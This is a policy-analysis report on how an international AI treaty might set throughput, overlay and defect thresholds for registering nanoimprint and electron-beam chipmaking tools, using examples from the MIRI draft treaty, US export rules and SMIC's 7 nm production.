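# Throughput and overlay thresholds for registering nanoimprint and electron-beam chipmaking tools under an AI treaty

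## Why an AI treaty would register chip-patterning tools, and how such tools are measured

Patterning tools are machines that put circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the thin discs that manufacturers cut into chips. A chip is a stack of layers and each layer needs its own pattern, so a chip plant (a "fab") sends every wafer through its patterning tools dozens of times. Optical scanners, which project an image of the pattern with light, do most of this patterning. Nanoimprint tools instead press the pattern into a liquid film with a template, and electron-beam tools draw it on the wafer. Companies sell both nanoimprint and electron-beam tools, but makers of advanced processors still rely on scanners.

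The chips that train and run large AI models come from a few plants, and several research groups have drafted international agreements that would restrain AI development by controlling those chips. Some of the drafts also cover the equipment that makes the chips. No such agreement is in force. Registration is a mild form of control in which a tool's owner declares the tool and its location to a treaty body. It still requires a rule for which tools to register, and a rule written for lithography scanners may fit nanoimprint and electron-beam tools badly.

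### From the chip back to the plant

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, contains a full draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs, gather AI chips into monitored facilities and track each new chip from fabrication to installation. The plan focuses on chips because they are expensive, specialised physical objects and frontier training takes thousands of them.

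Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise against relying on searches for secret data centers. Such sites may be hard to find, and improving methods of distributed training let many small sites work as one large one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow enough to monitor.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how detectable computing facilities of different sizes are. It measures them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI accelerator. Satellites can reliably identify a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. *Verifying International Agreements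 on AI* (2025) nonetheless makes it a goal to establish that nobody holds hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose monitoring every new chip from the time it is made, so that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

An undeclared plant would undo that. If it shipped 10,000 H100-class accelerators a year, 1,000 to each of ten buildings, none of the buildings would stand out from the air, and the hidden stock would grow every year. "Plan A" is the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-Chinese agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project's forecasters expect inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a cheating state would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with the other 1.5%. It would need less time if an undeclared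 plant kept adding to those chips.

In response to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI's Technical Governance Team points to supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers. This answer is reasonable for known suppliers, but weaker for a plant whose machines come from makers that auditors overlooked.

### What the proposals say about equipment

Scher and colleagues define AI chip manufacturing equipment broadly, as equipment for fabricating, testing, assembling or packaging AI chips. Lithography, or patterning, is their first example, and they leave the complete list to a future annex. Their Article VI treats equipment more strictly than chips. Transfers of chips between member states have a presumption of approval, whereas transfers of equipment need the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. Non-members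 face a presumption of denial for both. Equipment is treated more strictly because AI chips are typically used for a few years, but a production line can make them for many, and a state might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

The same article leaves transfers between members unrestricted when the equipment is for advanced chips other than AI chips. This exemption could matter a good deal for patterning tools, since a machine sold to a maker of phone chips can often also pattern AI accelerators. Article VI also has no registry for tools, whereas Article V requires members to report their large chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, at least every 90 days.

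*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closer to a registry, describing a hypothetical duty to notify an international organization of the existence, locations, technical specifications and identifiers of cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them". That phrase would cover a scanner, but it is unclear whether it would cover a laboratory electron-beam writer.

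Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Six include some tracking of chip production, three include plant inspections (among them *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024)), and two include export controls on plant equipment. The numerical thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the eight are all amounts of computing. Scher and colleagues do give one manufacturing figure, the 28-nanometre process node, but it defines which chips count as advanced and is not a performance threshold for tools. This literature does not seem to contain a resolution, overlay or throughput threshold for nanoimprint or electron-beam tools.

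The proposals do name the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, the most advanced optical type. Scher and colleagues list it among the key inputs to monitor because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives it as an example of equipment to restrict, alongside surveillance for new plants and inspection of existing ones. Monitoring only EUV scanners would miss the older immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers, led by SMIC, the country's main contract manufacturer, are acquiring and repurposing, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). ASML's customer list may also not remain a complete record of who has EUV machines. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*, a brief of a Reuters report, describes a prototype machine for cutting-edge chips that former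 ASML engineers completed in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today, because any plant able to do so would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to hold for the coming years. The protection weakens as a violation requires less computing, since a smaller and cruder plant would then be enough. They add that tracking manufacturing equipment alongside chips would strengthen control of plants as that happens. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a new way of making chips that needs no massive plant. He calls it speculative and unlikely in the near term, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature.

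A state that found a substitute for the EUV scanner, which costs up to nearly $400 million, would still have to buy or build dozens of other types of machine. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost of a new plant at $10-20 billion, of which 70-80% goes to equipment of all kinds. The case for registering patterning tools is therefore mostly about the future. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden data centers will become impossible to find before hidden plants do. Their view assumes that a covert plant stays larger than the data centers it supplies. How large the plant must be depends in part on how fast its patterning tools work and how many good chips they yield.

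A treaty would register tools because it is hard to define what counts as one plant, though registering only plants would be simpler. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives the example of two linked SMIC plants that work as one fab but count as separate facilities for US regulators. A scanner is harder to divide this way because it has a serial number.

### How a chip is built, and four ways to measure a tool

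To make one layer, a plant deposits a thin film of conductor or insulator on the wafer and coats it with resist, a material that changes when light or electrons strike it. The patterning tool changes the resist only in certain places, and a developer then washes part of it away. Nanoimprint shapes the resist by pressure, so it needs no developer. An etching machine cuts the film wherever it is bare, and the plant strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. The lowest layers hold the transistors and the densest wiring. Upper layers are coarser, so a plant can keep its best tools for the layers that need them.

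**Resolution** is the smallest feature that a tool can form. If a 300 mm wafer were enlarged to stretch roughly from New York to Washington, a 13 nm line, about the limit of most EUV scanners, would be as wide as a fingernail. Engineers usually quote resolution for dense, evenly spaced lines, which are harder to print than a single line. Process node names don't indicate resolution, since a "7 nm" chip need not contain any 7 nm feature. Resolution also depends on factors outside the machine, such as the design of the mask, the plate that carries the pattern in an optical scanner. Designers add small marks to the mask that never print but make the real features print more reliably. SPIE's *AI’s impact* reports that such marks can increase the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp, by as much as 29 percent.

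**Overlay** is the error in placing one layer's pattern on the layer beneath. If a wafer were enlarged to stretch from New York to Washington, an overlay of 2 nm would be the thickness of a coin. ChinaTalk's *Litho World & Commerce* explains that chips fail when a wire misses the contact below it, and that the tolerance is in single-digit nanometres. A machine's overlay figure depends on how the plant runs it. If the same machine patterns both layers, its consistent errors largely cancel out. In volume production, a wafer may pass through any machine in a matched set, which nearly doubles the overlay error. A treaty that named an overlay figure would have to state whether it applied to a single machine or a matched set.

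Overlay matters even more when a plant uses multiple patterning to print features finer than its scanner can resolve. This technique splits one dense layer into several coarser patterns. In the simplest version, the second set of lines must land in the gaps of the first, so any placement error becomes an error in the circuit's spacing. Multiple patterning also takes longer, because each additional exposure requires another pass through a scanner.

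**Throughput** is the number of wafer-layers a tool patterns in an hour, with a wafer-layer being one layer on one 300 mm wafer. A tool rated at 180 finishes one every 20 seconds. A chip with 60 patterned layers needs 60 passes, so the same tool working alone would complete three wafers an hour. A rating means little unless it is measured on a reference job with a fixed test pattern, resist and exposure setting, because an operator can make most tools look faster by choosing an easy pattern or a very sensitive resist.

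**Defect density** is the number of killer defects, those that stop a chip from working, per square centimetre. A density of 0.1 means one defect per 10 square centimetres on average. At that density, the main die of an H100, which covers about 8 square centimetres, would often have a defect, while a phone chip a tenth of the size would usually have none. Defects from every layer add up, so each patterning step must have a far lower defect density than the finished chip.

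### Three ways to form a pattern

An optical scanner shines light on a mask that carries the pattern of one layer at four times its final size (eight times in one direction on the newest EUV machines). Lenses, or mirrors in an EUV machine, shrink the image and focus it on the resist. The mask and wafer move in step past a narrow slit of light until the scanner has exposed one field, a rectangle of up to 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then moves to the next field. The finest line spacing follows from *R = k × λ / NA*, where *R* is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor *k* depends on the mask, the illumination and the resist, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion scanners use light of 193 nm and put water between the lens and wafer to raise *NA* to 1.35.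 Their smallest possible *R* is about 36 nm, and in production they reach about 38 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nm, so EUV machines can print much finer lines.

A nanoimprint stepper uses a transparent template that carries the pattern at its final size. The tool places tiny droplets of liquid resist on one field of the wafer, lowers the template onto them and waits while the liquid fills the grooves. It aligns marks on the template with marks on the wafer, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light, peels the template away and steps to the next field. The template limits the resolution, rather than the wavelength of the light, because no lens forms an image. The template maker therefore has to produce every feature as finely as it will appear on the wafer, usually starting from a master written by electron beam. Because the template touches the resist, a trapped particle can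 spoil the field, and if it damages the template, the same flaw appears in every later imprint. Filling the grooves also takes time, and rushing it leaves voids in the pattern.

An electron-beam writer needs no mask or template. Magnetic or electric fields focus electrons to a spot a few nanometres wide and steer it over the resist, while a computer switches the beam on and off according to a design file. Changing the circuit only requires changing the file, so these tools are popular for research and small batches. The minimum writing time is *t = D × A / I*, where *D* is the charge the resist needs per unit of area, *A* is the area to be written, and *I* is the beam current. A higher current shortens the writing time but blurs the spot, because electrons repel one another. Some manufacturers get around this by running many beams side by side.

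Single-beam writers in university laboratories have drawn lines 10 nm wide or less for decades. Their resolution is better than that of every immersion scanner and at least as good as that of most EUV machines, but one of them might need weeks or more to cover one layer of a single wafer with such lines. A registry of all tools able to form features under 20 nm would list large numbers of these laboratory instruments and omit the immersion scanners that SMIC is repurposing.

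## From a treaty's limit on chips to the speed and defect rate a tool needs

A registration rule that takes speed into account has to start from the number of undeclared accelerators a year that would matter. From that number, drafters can calculate how fast a patterning tool must work to make them and the highest defect rate at which it could still do so. The arithmetic is simple, but the starting number differs between proposals and several of the inputs are uncertain.

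### How many chips matter

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It would also require training runs above 10²² operations to be monitored and ban most runs above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Few hobbyists would exceed the 16-chip limit by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

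A limit on how many chips can be held is a poor guide to which tools to register, though. One wafer has room for about 63 chips of the H100's size, so a plant that finished one wafer a year and lost half the chips to defects would still exceed the limit. A registry based on that limit would have to list almost any machine that can pattern an AI chip, however slowly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale AI as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, which is roughly what near-frontier development takes. A much lower threshold would require inspecting consumer hardware. The paper adds that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be practical, because frontier projects were already near that scale in early 2025.

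A third candidate is 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest collection that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis, which tested a program for recognising data centers. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of these, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. They also think a state that tried to conceal its chips might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. So hiding starts to get difficult at roughly 10,000, and smaller collections can still be dangerous.

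How dangerous a given number of chips is depends on the treaty. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for their 16 chips, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Two other proposals set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips a little over three years. A violator of one of those treaties would probably want something like 100,000 chips, which could finish in four months.

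The calculations below assume a yardstick output of 10,000 H100-size accelerators a year so that tools can be compared. No treaty sets this figure. One million a year serves as a second reference point. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and estimate that on the order of a million have no traceable owner. A hidden plant making 10,000 a year would add about 1% a year to that untraced stock, while a plant making a million would double it in a year. The smaller plant therefore matters mainly if inspectors have already found most of the missing chips.

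The yardstick is a count of chips of a certain size, but treaties measure computing. A plant with older equipment would get less computing from the same area of silicon. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the H100 (2022), each H100 core does twice as much matrix arithmetic per clock cycle, on the same type of number, as a core of its 7 nm predecessor, the A100. The H100 also has more cores and runs them faster, so matching 10,000 H100s would take more than 20,000 A100s. But much of this gap comes from better design and would not limit a plant that used a new design with an old process. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) cites a rough estimate that, in recent Nvidia chips, smaller features raised 16-bit performance by a factor of 4.9 and better architecture by a factor of 7.2.

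### From chips to wafer-layers per hour

The output of a plant that depends on one type of patterning tool is

*accelerators per year = (wafer-layers per hour × operating hours ÷ layers the tool must pattern) × chips per wafer × yield*

The part in brackets is the number of finished wafers a year. Multiplying it by chips per wafer gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by yield gives the number that work. *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates the use of chipmaking capacity, reverses the second half of this calculation, dividing the number of accelerators by chips per wafer and yield to find how many wafers they took. Epoch AI also divides by a packaging yield, because manufacturers lose some working chips when joining them to their memory. For the H100's type of package this yield is 95–99%, so leaving it out changes the answer by about 5% at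 most.

The H100's main die has an area of 814 mm², according to NVIDIA. A 300 mm wafer has 87 times that area, but rectangles do not fill a circle. A common approximation subtracts the partial chips around the edge:

*chips per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the chip's area. For the H100, the formula gives about 87 − 23, or 63 chips per wafer after rounding down. At 50% yield, each wafer supplies 31 or 32 working chips, so the yardstick output of 10,000 chips a year needs about 320 wafers. If the tool has to pattern 20 layers on each wafer, the total is about 6,350 wafer-layers a year. To finish them in 7,000 operating hours, the tool must pattern 0.9 wafer-layers per hour, or one every 66 minutes.

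This is very slow by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that the world's plants completed about 2.4 million wafers of the 5 nm class in 2025, which works out to 320 in a little over an hour. A scanner rated at 180 wafer-layers per hour is 200 times faster than the yardstick requires, and could pattern the 20 layers for about two million accelerators a year. Making one million accelerators a year would require about 90 wafer-layers per hour, and making a thousand would require 0.09.

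These speeds are totals for a plant. Ten tools that each process 0.09 wafer-layers per hour produce as much as one tool at 0.9, provided they are equally accurate and clean. A rule that applied these speeds to each machine separately would miss them.

### How far the answer moves

The chip count is the least troublesome input. Epoch AI assumes the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which lowers the approximation to about 60 chips. Cerebras, which makes one giant chip from each wafer, counts 72 chips of the H100's size in *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025). The required speed stays between 0.8 and 1.0 with either count.

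The number of layers is much less certain. The figure of 20 assumes that only 20 layers are fine enough to need the tool and that ordinary older scanners pattern the rest. A violator with no other scanners would have to pattern every layer with the tool, which would triple the required speed for a chip with 60 layers. If better scanners were available for some of the fine layers, the tool might need to pattern only 10. Each extra pass for multiple patterning also counts as a layer.

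The 7,000 operating hours, or 80% of a year, are also an assumption. An experimental machine could easily spend half its time under repair or adjustment.

The evidence on yield is better. Epoch AI puts die yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with large chips near the low end, so 50% is reasonable for an H100-size chip at an experienced manufacturer. Yields on new processes can be far lower. Grunewald and Phenicie report that Samsung's first 3 nm process started at 10–20%, while TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced AI chips, reached 60–80% with its own. Such figures usually refer to a standard test chip, which may be much smaller than an accelerator. A hidden plant with unfamiliar tools would probably start near or below Samsung's figures.

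The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Assumption changed | Speed needed for 10,000 accelerators a year (wafer-layers per hour) |
|---|---|
| None (63 chips per wafer, 50% yield, 20 layers, 7,000 hours) | 0.9 |
| 72 chips per wafer | 0.8 |
| 85% yield | 0.5 |
| 10% yield | 4.5 |
| 10 layers | 0.45 |
| 60 layers | 2.7 |
| 3,500 operating hours | 1.8 |

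The effects of these changes multiply. The plant needs 27 wafer-layers per hour with 10% yield, 60 layers and 3,500 hours, but less than 0.3 with 85% yield and ten layers. The starting values therefore give an order of magnitude at best. For registration, the cases favourable to a violator deserve more weight, because a threshold of 0.9 wafer-layers per hour would miss a competent violator whose tool ran at 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 would catch more harmless machines, but registering each one would take only some paperwork.

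### The defects a tool can afford

Yield depends on how many killer defects land on each chip. In the simplest model they fall at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If a chip has area *A* and the wafer has *D* killer defects per unit of area, the average chip receives *A × D* of them. Now divide the chip into a large number *n* of tiny squares, each with a chance of *AD/n* of being hit. The chance that every square escapes is (1 − *AD/n*)ⁿ, which approaches an exponential as *n* grows:

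*yield = exp(−A × D)*

The H100's die covers 8.14 cm². For a yield of 50%, *A × D* must equal 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so *D* can be at most 0.085 killer defects per cm². A whole wafer has an area of 707 cm², so it can have about 60 killer defects. If 20 layers share this allowance equally, each may add about three per wafer. Each layer must then leave 96.6% of the chips unharmed, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5.

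Three defects per wafer per layer is a loose limit, because it assigns the whole allowance to the 20 layers the tool patterns. Etching, deposition and the coarser layers also add defects, and misaligned layers spoil chips too. If these used up half the allowance, the tool could add only 1.5 defects per wafer per layer.

A faster tool can make up for a limited number of defects. With ten killer defects per wafer per layer instead of three, the yield falls to 10% and the plant needs 4.5 wafer-layers per hour to reach the yardstick output. With 20, the yield falls to 1% and the plant needs 45 wafer-layers per hour. Every further ten defects multiply the required speed by ten. At some point the cost of wafers and of the plant's other machines also limits the violator, since at 1% yield those machines have to process 50 times as many wafers as at 50% yield.

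For comparison, Cerebras gives the defect density of TSMC's 5 nm process as about 0.001 per mm² (0.1 per cm²). At that density, the formula gives a yield of 44% for an H100-size chip. One of the world's cleanest processes would therefore miss the 50% target if every defect were fatal.

The formula can err in either direction. It often underestimates yield for a given average defect density, because real defects tend to cluster and several on one chip do no more harm than one. For nanoimprint it can overestimate yield, because template flaws repeat. An H100-size chip fills nearly all of the 858 mm² exposure field, so each imprint makes one chip, and a single fatal flaw in the template would spoil every chip until someone replaced it. The average density could still seem acceptable, at about 0.12 per cm². For nanoimprint tools, a treaty would therefore need to account for how often a flaw repeats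 as well as how many flaws there are. The section on nanoimprint steppers covers what actual imprint tools achieve.

### Designs that tolerate defects

Chip designers tolerate some defects by building more copies of a part than the product needs and switching off the bad ones after testing. According to NVIDIA, the full design behind the H100 has 144 processor cores, but the main server version uses 132 and the plug-in card version uses 114. The product also uses only five of the die's six memory stack connections and 50 of its 60 megabytes of on-chip cache.

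The cores come in pairs, so the server version can work without six pairs and the plug-in version without 15. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures, the plug-in version still had 80% of the server version's peak performance on 16-bit numbers. A violator has no product range to protect and could use chips with even fewer working cores.

Spare cores help only if a defect lands in a core. If, for illustration, replaceable parts cover 60% of the die, only the other 40%, about 3.3 cm², has to be free of defects. At TSMC's 0.1 defects per cm², the yield then rises from 44% to 72%. The defect density that still allows a 50% yield rises from 0.085 to 0.21 per cm², or from three killer defects per wafer per layer to seven or eight. At that higher density, the circuitry without spares limits the yield, because the average die has only one defect in its replaceable parts and can lose six pairs of cores. Redundancy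 also helps with nanoimprint's repeating flaws, because a flaw inside a core disables the same core on every chip and leaves the rest of the chip usable.

Cerebras takes the idea much further. Its chip is a 46,225 mm² square cut from a whole wafer. At 0.1 defects per cm² it should collect about 46 defects, and the formula puts the chance of a perfect chip at about 1 in 10²⁰. The company still sells these chips and reports yields comparable to those of ordinary large chips. It can do so because the cores are tiny. According to Lockwood's technical notes on the Cerebras system, the wafer has around 970,000 physical cores, of which 900,000 are in use. Each takes up about 0.05 mm², including its share of the surrounding circuitry, against nearly 6 mm² for an H100 core, so a defect disables about a hundredth as much silicon.

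With 70,000 spare cores and 46 expected defects, such a design could in principle tolerate a much higher defect rate. How much higher is hard to say, because defects in wiring or power supply can disable many cores at once. Still, this tolerance weakens any rule that would exempt a tool because its defect rate is too high for an H100. A state could design a chip around the tool's faults, although this would take time. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

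Another approach is to divide the processor into smaller chips, called chiplets, and join them in one package. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is 67% for a chip half the H100's size and 82% for one a quarter of its size. The manufacturer tests the chiplets before joining them, so a defect ruins one chiplet rather than the whole processor. Smaller chips also waste less of the wafer's edge. A wafer fits about 140 half-size chips, enough for 70 accelerators, compared with 63 full-size chips. At 0.085 defects per cm², the density that gave full-size chips a 50% yield, 71% of the half-size chips work, and the speed needed for the yardstick output drops from 0.9 to just under 0.6.

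Some of that gain is lost in packaging, which is more complex with several chiplets. Epoch AI reports that the packaging method introduced for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which have more than one processor die, had lower yields at first. A mask change had fixed the problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes somewhat lower yields for the new method than for the older one.

### Stockpiles

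All these speeds assume that the violator wants its 10,000 accelerators within a year. If it can wait five years, it needs only 2,000 a year, and 0.18 wafer-layers per hour is enough. If it can wait ten years, 0.09 is enough. Setting a threshold in wafer-layers per hour therefore implies a judgement about how long a violation may take to build up.

Accelerators normally go out of date in a few years, which would discourage a slow build-up, but under a treaty they may stay useful for longer. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, so a hidden stock of old chips would not fall behind as fast as it does today. The draft also lets its Executive Council cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no member can build up a surplus from declared plants and then withdraw.

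A violator can also stockpile parts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, report that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. Huawei used this "die bank" for much of its AI accelerator output in 2024 and 2025, while SMIC was still learning to make the dies in volume. Chinese buyers also stockpiled the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that accelerators use. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of American controls on HBM and their enforcement. A treaty that announced its rules in advance would risk a similar rush to buy tools as well as chips. SMIC already stockpiles equipment ahead of new controls, according to the same article.

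### When memory and packaging set the limit

To become an accelerator, a working processor die needs several stacks of HBM beside it and an advanced packaging process to connect them (TSMC's is called CoWoS). Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make HBM for frontier accelerators, and TSMC dominates the packaging. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of any one component can hold up the whole supply of accelerators.

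More patterning tools would have added few AI accelerators in 2025, because the shortage was in memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI accelerators used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI had earlier put the logic share at 12% and also concluded that packaging and HBM were the main bottlenecks.

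A shortage of HBM also seems to limit China's chip production. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that the country could make more than five million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026 if it had enough HBM. They expected its main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. They consider slower types of memory an unsuitable substitute for training leading language models with reinforcement learning or running them at large scale.

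Monitoring memory and leaving patterning tools alone might be enough to stop large violations, since one million H100s need five million stacks, which would be hard to divert unnoticed. But the yardstick output of 10,000 accelerators needs only 50,000 stacks, about 0.4% of the 13 million that China had procured by the time of the forecast. A small theft or old warehouse stock could supply that many. Packaging is no tighter a constraint at this scale. TSMC could process at least 65,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2025, and 10,000 accelerators would take less than a week of that capacity even if each wafer carried only one. A hidden plant could not book time at TSMC so easily, but it would need very little packaging equipment of its own.

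A state that could not obtain any HBM would have to make its own. Its plant would then have to pattern wafer-layers for memory chips as well as processors, so it would need a higher total speed than the formula gives for processors alone.

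## Immersion scanners and the 1.50 nm line: an overlay threshold in practice

A tool that is fast and clean enough to make the yardstick output must also place each layer accurately on the one beneath, and the accuracy it needs depends on the generation of chip. The best-documented attempt to write such a requirement into law concerns optical machines. Since November 2023 the United States has sorted immersion scanners by overlay, with the main dividing line at 1.50 nm. Chinese plants have bought scores of scanners with overlay just above that line and can still make AI accelerators with them.

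### The overlay each chip generation needs

A common rule of thumb is that overlay error should be no more than a fifth of the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The densest wiring in a 28 nm-class processor repeats about every 90 nm, so its half-pitch is about 45 nm and its overlay tolerance about 9 nm. An immersion scanner can print that wiring in one exposure. The smallest half-pitch it can print this way in production is about 38 nm, so later generations with finer wiring need multiple patterning.

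| Chip generation | Densest wiring, line to line (nm) | Immersion exposures for that layer | Overlay tolerance (nm) | Tolerance for each exposure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 90 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 14 nm | 64 | 2 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 7 nm | 40 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5 nm | 30 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 2.1 |

The spacings are approximate, and the tolerances are estimates from the rule of thumb.

The last column is tighter because multiple patterning turns placement errors into uneven spacing. When two exposures print alternate lines, an error of 3 nm turns a row of 20 nm gaps into gaps of 17 and 23 nm. Lines may short-circuit across the narrow gaps, and the uneven spacing changes how fast signals travel. Plants also tend to align both exposures to the layer below rather than to each other. If the two exposures have independent errors of typical size *e*, the typical error between them is √2 × *e*. To keep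 that below 4 nm, each exposure must be within 2.8 nm.

Chipmakers can avoid part of this problem with self-aligned patterning. They coat the sides of the first set of lines with a thin film, then remove the lines. The remaining film forms a pattern with twice as many lines, so they don't have to align a second exposure with the gaps. The plant still has to cut the long lines into separate wires, and each cut needs its own accurately placed exposure.

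Whether a scanner meets these tolerances also depends on which overlay figure is used. ASML rates its NXT:1980Di, a widely used immersion scanner, at 1.6 nm when the same machine prints both layers and 2.5 nm when different machines in a matched set print them. Both figures are below the 2.8 nm allowed for a 7 nm-class chip, but warped wafers and imperfect masks add further errors. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if these further errors come to 2 nm, the total is 2.6 nm on a single machine, which is within the limit, and 3.2 nm across the set, which exceeds it.

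A large plant that ties each wafer to one scanner loses flexibility, because wafers have to queue for that machine. A small hidden plant would not have this problem, because the yardstick output would take up a small fraction of one scanner's time and every critical layer could go through the same machine. The single-machine figure is therefore more relevant to a treaty concerned with small plants.

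### The American rule

The overlay line comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule issued by the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. EUV scanners fall under the rule whatever their overlay. A scanner that uses light of 193 nm or longer must meet two tests, a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay within the limit. The agency calculates resolution with the usual formula for line spacing, wavelength × *K* ÷ numerical aperture. Because *K* varies from plant to plant, the rule has to fix a value, and the choice matters a great deal. For an immersion scanner with a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35:

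- *K* = 0.35 gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nm, and the scanner escapes.
- *K* = 0.25 gives 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nm, and the scanner meets the first test.

The earlier American entry set *K* at 0.35, so every immersion scanner counted as a 50 nm machine, although plants were already printing finer lines with them. The 2023 rule lowered *K* to 0.25, effective 17 November 2023.

Under the old entry, with *K* at 0.35, a 193 nm scanner would have needed a numerical aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nm. No scanner with water between the lens and the wafer could have met that test, because its numerical aperture cannot exceed water's refractive index of about 1.44. With *K* at 0.25, the scanner needs an aperture of only 1.07. Scanners without water cannot exceed 1, so the resolution test now amounts to checking whether a 193 nm scanner uses immersion, and the overlay threshold has to distinguish between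 immersion scanners.

The rule uses dedicated chuck overlay, which is the overlay figure for a single machine. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security put two overlay bands in the same entry. In December 2024 its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* moved the looser band to an entry with lighter controls.

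| Single-machine overlay of an immersion scanner | American treatment since December 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | Stricter entry (3B001): licence needed for any buyer in China or another arms-embargoed country |
| Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | Lighter entry (3B993): restrictions aimed at particular plants |
| Above 2.40 nm | Neither entry |

The agency reasoned that equipment in the lighter entry, the band just above 1.50 nm, did not justify a nationwide licence requirement because it has legitimate uses in older types of production, even though it can also help make advanced chips. Whether a tool in this band needs a licence depends largely on the buyer, whereas below 1.50 nm it depends on the machine. The NXT:1980Di, at 1.6 nm, falls in the lighter band by 0.1 nm.

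Immersion scanners come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States has to regulate them through their American content. Foreign machines with only a small share of American parts are normally exempt. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the permitted American share to zero for scanners in the looser band if the buyer meant to make advanced chips, unless the exporting country already controlled the same machines.

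An owner can also improve a scanner's overlay after buying it, which is why the 2024 rule covers two kinds of measuring equipment. One measures the shape of each wafer before exposure so that the scanner can correct for warping. The other measures overlay to within 0.5 nm after the resist is developed, and the plant uses the results to adjust the scanner. A registry that recorded only the overlay figure at delivery would miss these improvements.

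Neither scanner entry sets a minimum speed. Throughput appears only in a provision on upgrades, which covers equipment that raises a controlled scanner's wafers per hour by more than 1%. (Imprint and direct-write tools have overlay limits of their own.)

### How SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips

SMIC sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without using EUV scanners, as Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres recount in the American Enterprise Institute's report on immersion scanners. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 patterning steps. For about a dozen of the most critical layers, an immersion scanner needs two to four exposures where an EUV scanner needs one. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese plants therefore use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

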